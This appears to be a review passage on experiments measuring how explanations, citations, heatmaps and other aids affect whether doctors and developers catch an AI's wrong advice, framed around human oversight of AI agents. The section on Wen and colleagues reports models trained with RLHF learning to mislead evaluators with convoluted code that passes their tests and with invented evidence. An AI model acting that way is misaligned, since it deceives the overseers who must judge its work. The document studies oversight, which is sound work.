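Verbal hedges worked better in some earlier studies, where phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. General warnings do little. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, and helped them detect errors in three tasks. A description of the AI's weak spots can show people which answers to check, unlike a notice that appears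 on every answer.

### The formats side by side

Where people saw no verdict, the table's over-reliance figure is their error rate on questions that the AI in the comparison group got wrong, and the under-reliance figure is their error rate on questions it got right. For debate, both columns show the same overall error rate. The experiments used different tasks, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

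| Format and what it replaced | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources added to a bare answer | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27% | 11 to 30 seconds more |
| Sources and a rationale added to a bare answer | 78% → 77% | 33% → 20% | 15 to 33 seconds more |
| Raw passages instead of a verdict and rationale | 65% → 46% | 13% → 21% | 1.5 minutes more |
| Arguments for both sides instead of a verdict and rationale | 65% → 44% | 13% → 27% | Two paragraphs to read instead of one |
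| Debate instead of a single adviser | 63% → 30% | 16% → 30% | About 11 minutes per claim in either format |
| Trained pointers added to the text alone | Not measured; overall errors 50% → 36% | Not measured | A few short lines to read |
| Forced pause when trust is high | Fell | Did not rise enough to cancel the gain | 10 seconds more |
| Explanation matched to trust, with a language model | 56% → 42% at high trust | 65% → 44% at low trust | An explanation to read when trust is very high or low |
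| Account of uncertainty added to evidence and a verdict | 36% → 32%, not significant | 27% → 29%, not significant | More to read, but people opened fewer documents |
| General warning that the AI makes mistakes | Little or no change | Little or no change | Almost none |

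## Experiments with clinicians

If explanations help people catch an AI's errors, they should help doctors, who train for years to make the judgements being tested and whose mistakes at work can kill someone. Medicine also suits these experiments because researchers can deliberately give wrong advice on cases with a settled diagnosis. Most of the experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient, often with an X-ray or another scan.

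The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether such a review works. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

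Each clinician reviewed two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three, for instance one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model.

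| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 points, and adding heatmaps recovered about 2 of them. That recovery wasn't statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but they fell far short of reversing the drop. The Hospitalist reported that most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

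Some participants diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heatmap highlighted the bones instead of the lungs. Bone density changes with age, and the model was really detecting old age. The researchers had expected this bias to be obvious, and Sarah Jabbour, the first author, thought participants would see it and stop relying on the model.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features the model detected there. To see the bias, a clinician had to notice the coloured bones, guess that the model was using bone density, and realise that it was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before they can use it. Few of the clinicians in the study read heatmaps as part of their job, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have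 understood them better.

Even a clinician who worked all this out would know only that the prediction had no good support. The 81-year-old patient could still have pneumonia. To reject the advice with confidence, the clinician needs facts about the patient, such as whether the lungs are clear where an infection would show, or which findings point to heart failure instead. It would also help to know how often the model is wrong about patients of this age. A heatmap contains none of this information. Even a bright patch over the lung doesn't make the advice safe to follow, because several conditions can show up in the same place.

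For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a list of the files it read before it proposed an action. In the example of the 14 branches, an overseer who thought to check the list might notice that the agent never looked inside three of them, but wouldn't learn from it that those three contained a colleague's only copy.

### Right advice with wrong explanations, and the reverse

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. One set came with only the AI's suggested finding, and the other three added a heatmap, a written explanation or both. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically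 correct.

Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the advice was wrong, however, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text alone made people more likely to agree with the AI in general. They agreed 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other sets.

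The effect of an explanation also depended on whether its quality matched that of the advice:

| Advice | Explanation | Example | What tended to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less correct | The AI wrongly suggests collapsed lung tissue | Errors in the explanation helped to expose the bad advice |
| Wrong | More correct | The AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs | People accepted more bad advice, by 10.1 points for text compared with no explanation |
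| Right | Less correct | The AI correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled food or fluid | People doubted good advice, though less with text than with heatmaps |
| Right | More correct | The AI correctly suggests pneumonia | People accepted more good advice |

When good explanations came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice, combining text with a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Text alone didn't help even in these cases. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Kayser and colleagues made many such comparisons, so the smaller effects need to be replicated.

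Errors in an explanation can therefore warn the reader that the advice is wrong, if they are more common when it is wrong and the reader can spot them. Text seems to have made these errors harder to spot. Adding a heatmap may have given readers something to compare the text with. For example, they could notice that the text described fluid at the bottom of the lung while the heatmap highlighted the shoulder. But clinicians don't know in advance which row of the table a case belongs to, and text did the most harm when an explanation full of true statements led to a false diagnosis.

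The participants liked text explanations best and heatmaps least. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, though both used the same classifier. They spent an average of 36 seconds on each X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with both text and a heatmap.

### Arrows, patient histories and prescribing rules

Some of the best evidence that explanations help clinicians comes from Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 223 doctors eight chest X-rays, each with a written diagnosis that supposedly came from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. On half the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis.

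Doctors in internal and emergency medicine did 5.7% better with arrows. Radiologists did 3.4% better, which wasn't significant, but they had less room to improve. The non-radiologists got 87% of cases right with arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, about as good as the 88% that radiologists got without arrows and with advice labelled as coming from a colleague.

Unlike heatmaps, these arrows were placed by a senior radiologist on the visible sign of disease, so a doctor could look at the spot and see it. They are closer to the highlighted path through a maze than to a record of what influenced a model. However, all the advice was correct and a doctor scored a point by agreeing, so the experiment measured only the equivalent of the legitimate-approval rate. Gaube and colleagues say that doctors in their earlier study, which used the same cases, often failed to dismiss wrong advice,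 and that these doctors would probably have failed too.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a smaller benefit in a test with brain scans. The 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised this to 88.5%, but the improvement was not significant.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each of 24 drugs as a poor, fair or best choice for each patient, scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. Clinicians made 5 choices alone and 12 with a simulated AI, which recommended a best choice 8 times and a poor one 4 times.

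Each recommendation came with one of three kinds of explanation or none. One kind was a placebo, a sentence stating that the recommendation depended on the patient's diagnostic codes. Another listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. The third gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
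|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation. Correct recommendations didn't raise this score significantly, with or without an explanation. Wrong recommendations lowered it to 0.299 on average. Clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation was explained with facts from the patient's history, the only type of explanation that Jacobs and colleagues singled out as lowering scores significantly compared with no AI.

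The list of facts didn't do significantly worse than the other explanations, so it may not have added any harm of its own. But it left out when to avoid a drug, which a prescriber needs to know. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom the drug is a poorer choice. A rule that includes this can expose that kind of mistake, while a list of facts that favoured the drug may not. Scores for prescribing rules were higher, as expected if the omission mattered, but the difference could be chance.

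Clinicians would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, so they lost far more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. But their scores were low partly because several antidepressants can be reasonable for the same patient, and only the answer preferred by five specialists counted as correct.

### Doctors advised by language models

Access to a good model doesn't by itself make doctors better at diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned half of 50 doctors to use a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those doctors scored 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

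More recent trials have planted errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got advice without the planted errors. Their top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. About 70% of participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

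This trial shows that wrong advice does harm, but it didn't vary the explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied it in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. One group got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification, and a third got step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

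Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. How often the radiologists followed the advice suggests a different explanation:

| Output from GPT-4 | AI's accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
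|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the five ranked diagnoses, the figures refer to the top one.

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning followed its wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning did better because they followed more of the right advice, and because the AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The researchers still found an advantage for the reasoning after adjusting statistically for whether the AI was correct. But when they kept only the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

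The ranked list did badly because radiologists often accepted a wrong first entry. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. If so, an approval prompt that lists a few possible risks could have the same effect. However, each format was wrong in only four to seven cases, and not always the same ones, so the mistakes in some formats may have been more convincing.

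In another study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. The doctors answered alone, then again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a final time after seeing its reasoning. The list improved their scores, but the reasoning brought no significant further gain. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors usually failed to improve or did worse, and the reasoning neither changed this nor led them to the missing diagnosis. Over-reliance doesn't explain all of the failure to improve, since a list without the right answer was unlikely to help.

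*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained many errors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), citations made doctors much more willing to accept a language model's advice and seem to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad. With the model's help, the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, the doctor adopted its advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor adopted its advice 8% of the time without a citation and 65% with one. Calculated from these rates, *d′*, a measure of how well the doctors told good advice from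 bad, falls from 1.0 without citations to 0.4 with them.

By contrast, sources made laypeople accept fewer wrong answers in the experiment with Theta, but those sources were mostly accurate. The questions may also partly explain the doctors' result, since the study compared advice that had a citation with advice that didn't. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the presence of a source as evidence that someone has checked it.

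The most encouraging trial gave doctors information about whether the advice was likely to be right. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

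A traffic light can differ between good and bad recommendations, which is what a doctor needs, even though it doesn't show how ChatGPT reached its answer. The trial doesn't separate the traffic light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. The planted errors also favoured the method, because nothing in particular would have led the other models to make the same ones. Half the recommendations were wrong, so becoming more suspicious of all of them would have harmed doctors' decisions less than it would with a reliable AI.

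### Does expertise protect?

Specialists resist wrong advice better than novices, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

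| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists had almost the same accuracy when the suggestion was right. The most experienced were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when it was wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

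Less expert doctors often gain more from good advice. The arrows on X-rays clearly helped only the non-radiologists, and in the study of blood diseases the junior doctors and non-specialists improved while the haematologists didn't. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that non-specialists and junior trainees also agree with wrong AI output more often. A user who can't read code is in a similar position when an agent explains a command, because the explanation may be the most useful information on the screen and also the hardest for them to question.

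Knowing about AI is a different skill from knowing medicine, and it protects clinicians from AI errors less than one might hope. The doctors in Pakistan had completed their AI course and still followed planted errors. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. But most of the recommendations were right, and the more familiar clinicians were less accurate and more confident. The experiments that matched explanations to trust showed that, even among doctors, trust in a particular AI affects whether they follow its mistakes.

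### From vignettes to patients

A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat an examination or order a blood test. Participants in vignette studies usually can't, so these studies may underestimate how well doctors reject bad advice. Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong.

Other features of the experiments could make doctors look better than they are. In most of the experiments that planted errors, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong, which gave the doctors, like the crowdworkers, a reason to keep checking. Participants also worked through only a few cases in one sitting, without a full ward waiting, and had no time to form a habit of approving whatever appeared.

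*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to real practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, deciding for themselves what to ask. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors without the assistant couldn't use any reference material, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

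The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, which let the researchers measure how often doctors would have made its mistakes anyway. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the 55.8% was probably the doctors' own error, but without the comparison, all of it might have looked like over-reliance.

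None of these experiments tracked how the decisions affected patients, so a wrong diagnosis that a blood test would have corrected the next day counts the same as one that would have killed the patient.

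## Experiments with developers judging code

Unlike a doctor in a vignette study, who can't order a blood test, a developer who doubts a piece of code can usually run it. Code review is also closer than diagnosis to an overseer's work. The reviewer checks a proposed change before it becomes part of a project and either approves it or sends it back, and a bad change usually does no harm until someone approves it.

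### What a reviewer has to go on

Reviewers mostly read a diff, which lists the lines added and deleted. It records every change to the program's text, but the reader has to work out what the program will now do. A test result shows whether the program produced the expected output on one particular input. A prose summary by the author, such as "fixed the overflow in the variance calculation", is only a claim, and it reads the same whether or not the code supports it.

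*Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of incorrect code that passed every test. A statistics program multiplied the sizes of two samples, each containing 1,500 numbers, and then multiplied the result by 3,001. The answer, about 6.75 billion, was too large for the type of number the program used, so it came out negative and a later square root failed. An automatic repair tool produced 33 patches, or small corrections, that passed every test. One correctly changed the type of number. Another wrongly replaced the product of the two sample sizes with four times the first, but it passed because the test that had originally failed only required the final result to be above 0.1. The paper also cites an experiment in which a wrong patch that passed the tests lowered developers' success at fixing a bug by 65%, compared with having no patch.

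Many developers check AI-written code less than they could. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about coding with AI. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 26.7% used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Almost everyone (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that turned out to contain a subtle bug.

### Explanations that repeat the code

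Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 isolate the effect of an explanation on whether developers accept faulty code. The clearest is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), where 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's result is right. Language models wrote the assertions, and half were wrong. Some assertions had no comment, and others had a comment explaining what they checked. These comments described the assertion exactly, added a condition, left one out, or added one and left out another.

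Programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about 0.6. They were about equally confident in both cases. For example, one function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats, and the wrong assertion expected some repeats to stay in. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised it as right.

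Comments didn't make people significantly more accurate on either kind of assertion, although people spent 11 to 20 seconds longer on assertions that had one. Even exact comments didn't help. An exact comment on a wrong assertion accurately describes the wrong check, so the programmer still has to compare that check with what the function is supposed to do.

Comments that left out a condition may have made people's judgements less accurate. People were right 54.3% of the time with these comments and 62.7% of the time with no comment. That difference wasn't significant, but people were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Explanations didn't clearly raise acceptance of faulty code in this experiment, but incomplete ones made people significantly more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5) without making their judgements more accurate.

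Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging assertions. The easier assertions to judge were usually those whose conditions they could match one by one with the function's description. When developers thought an assertion was wrong, they often confirmed this by finding an input that would make it fail. An explanation that supplied such an input might have been more useful than a comment, but the experiment didn't include that kind of explanation.

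*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) varied the explanation but not the quality of the advice. Thirty-four people with programming experience accepted or rejected nine real changes to a Python project, each accompanied by a recommendation from GPT-4o. They agreed with 67% of the recommendations when they saw no explanation, 89% when they saw a list of reasons, and 77% when they saw the list plus detailed notes on specific lines of code. Only the difference between the first two figures was statistically significant, and a flaw in the randomisation may have affected all three.

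Every recommendation matched what the project had decided, so the study can't show whether the reasons improved people's judgement or just made them more willing to agree. People rated the most detailed version highest for trust but followed it less often than the plain list of reasons. One participant overrode the AI's correct conclusion because its argument seemed to contradict it. A contradiction that might expose a bad action can therefore also make an overseer reject good advice.

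Other studies measured whether people used the code or the explanation. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which AI-written comments affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, whatever their expertise. The experiment measured adoption by how closely people's solutions resembled the AI's, so it doesn't show whether the comments helped anyone find a mistake. Participants in the user study in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) largely ignored the summaries that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote of its own edits. Over half complained that the amount of code made it hard to tell whether the program did what they wanted.

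### Programs trained to pass inspection

Developers can also misjudge code because of how the model that wrote it was trained. Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong outputs harder to spot.

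They had people judge outputs from the same model before and after the training. For questions about a long passage, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and the model's argument for it. For programming problems, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they gave a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was a reasonable stand-in for human approval because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, and their judgements matched the stand-in almost as closely as they matched each other.

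| What the training rewarded | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Answers that careful evaluators would probably accept | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers that ordinary chatbot users would probably prefer | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

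Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs were also more convoluted, which led evaluators to rely more on tests. On the reading questions, the model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

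Both models were small and are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The result for programs also comes from only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant. The mechanism is still a concern, because passing a test is weaker evidence that code is correct if its author could tailor it to that test. An overseer should give more weight to tests that the agent neither wrote nor saw.

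### Criticism instead of justification

A model can also look for faults in code instead of defending it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote parts of a program and explain what was wrong with each. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program.

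Other contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT to create difficult cases. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a program required. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the AI's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

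CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and often deleted comments from it. Their reviews covered the serious problems more fully than reviews by people working alone, and about as fully as CriticGPT's. They had fewer false alarms and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by unaided people.

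CriticGPT also found errors that people had missed in ChatGPT's training data. It reviewed answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, people who checked the answer with its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that there was a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person, without seeing any criticism, rated answers that the first had rated flawless, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two groups of answers differed because CriticGPT had picked out suspicious ones, but picking out answers to recheck is part of how it helps an overseer.

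Every program in the main comparisons by McAleese and colleagues contained a known bug, and contractors judged the reviews, so the study doesn't show how often a false alarm would lead someone to reject sound code. The programs were also short, and the researchers didn't investigate bugs spread across many lines, which a critic may not be able to trace to a single location.

Newer critics still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a set of 584 test cases with known defects, the best AI reviewers found about a third of the defects. One commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. An overseer who sees a few sensible criticisms could easily conclude that the rest of the code is fine. The other reviewers in the test couldn't run code or use tools, and a critic that can may find more.

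There is less evidence on what developers do with these criticisms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an open-source study in which developers rejected most comments from AI agents, and an industrial study that found useful comments mixed with faulty ones. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at a Swedish company generally preferred to have an AI review ready at the start rather than ask for help as they went, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

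### Marking the code to check

A simpler aid is to highlight the parts of a program that are most likely to be wrong. Language models write code in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. One approach is to highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

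To find the likely edits, they first asked nine programmers to correct the AI's code, six per problem, and highlighted whatever at least four of the six changed. Another 30 programmers then corrected the same code, with up to ten minutes for each of three problems. Each of them got one problem with each kind of highlighting and one with none.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
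|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Developers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. They were also faster than with no highlighting, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

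Improbable tokens are a poor guide to errors because a token can have a low probability for harmless reasons. Many names would suit a variable, for example, so each one is improbable. Wrong tokens can also have a high probability. On one problem, highlighting improbable tokens missed a wrong function name and several obvious syntax errors. People can also mistake probable code for correct code. *HiLDe* (2025) tested a tool that shows alternatives within AI-written code. Some participants without the tool assumed that whatever appeared most often was correct, and some who had it were puzzled that the model's most likely solution wasn't the best one.

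The result for likely edits is close to a best case, because other people had already corrected the same code. An overseer would need a system that can predict errors in code nobody has checked. Even when a highlight is accurate, fixing the highlighted code can leave another error in place. On one problem, deleting the single highlighted character made the program pass all the tests, but it still failed in a case the tests didn't cover.

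### Code labelled as AI-written

Some companies require developers to label AI-written code, hoping that reviewers will check it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones had the label.

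Reviewers looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. On the most demanding passage, which was 25 lines long, they spent about 15 seconds, or 60%, longer. Many had said that they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they weren't reading it in finer detail.

This shows that a label attracts attention, but not that it helps reviewers catch more errors, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them reviewers found. They cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs, but that is only a correlation. In another study they cite, reviewers who thought a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at the tests. That could be a sensible way to check behaviour,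 or a mistake if the machine had written the patch specifically to pass those tests.

The label in the eye-tracking study also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it. Some treated the prompt as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. A user's request is better for this check than an agent's summary, because the agent may have written the summary to fit the code.

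A label can also change people's choices even when it gives no information about quality. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four security flaws. AI had written all the patches, but after each choice the researchers said that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this information, but those who switched tended to choose the supposedly human patch, and some admitted that the label was the reason. Participants also said they favoured patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw, but the experiment didn't vary the explanation.

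*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of real projects in which changes co-written with AI were accepted faster than changes by people alone, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Reviewers may have checked the AI code less carefully, but the changes may also have been simpler, or developers may have checked them before submitting them. Speed and the number of comments can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither measures how many faulty changes were accepted.

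### Seeing what the code does

The strongest result in favour of extra information comes from an experiment that showed developers how programs behaved. Wang and colleagues built a tool called iFix that runs several patches and lists the resulting values side by side. For the overflow, iFix would show that the wrong patch produces 6,000 where the product of the two sample sizes should be 2,250,000.

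Twenty-eight programmers each tried to fix three bugs by choosing from patches that all passed the tests. For one bug they had iFix, for another an older tool that narrows down the patches by asking questions, and for the third only ordinary programming tools. All 28 chose a correct patch with iFix, compared with 26 using the older tool and 20 using ordinary tools. The programmers took 7.5 minutes on average with iFix, 11.1 with the older tool and 11.8 with ordinary tools.

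The values may not account for all of the benefit, because iFix also grouped similar patches so that people had fewer to read. Every list included a correct patch, so nobody had to decide whether to reject them all, as an overseer might. Still, all 28 participants used the table of values, and 27 didn't open a debugger, the usual tool for stepping through a program.

If an agent claims to have fixed a bug, a developer can use each kind of material to check a different part of the claim:

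| Material | What a developer can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | Whether the agent changed what it claims to have changed | The effects may depend on code outside the diff |
| Test result | Whether the program works on the tested inputs | Other inputs may fail, and the agent may have aimed at the test |
| Values from a run | How the program reached its result on those inputs | Other inputs may fail |
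| Criticism tied to a line | Whether that line has the alleged fault | The critic may have missed worse faults |
| Summary | Nothing without the code or a test | The agent may have left out the part that matters |

A summary can still save time by showing the developer where to look. The evidence that the fix works has to come from the diff and a run on inputs that the agent didn't choose. A criticism is most useful when it comes with an input that makes the program fail, because the developer can check the criticism by running the program.

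## Older experiments with pilots, drone operators and security warnings

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were asking what an automated aid should display long before language models existed. Their experiments involved pilots, people directing teams of unmanned vehicles, and computer users shown a security warning. The technology was much simpler than an AI agent, but participants similarly had to decide whether to go along with a recommendation or request that might be wrong.

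### Telling pilots what is happening or what to do

Ice can make an aircraft hard to control, and the right response depends on where the ice is, which pilots often can't tell. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, but they can't always see the tail.

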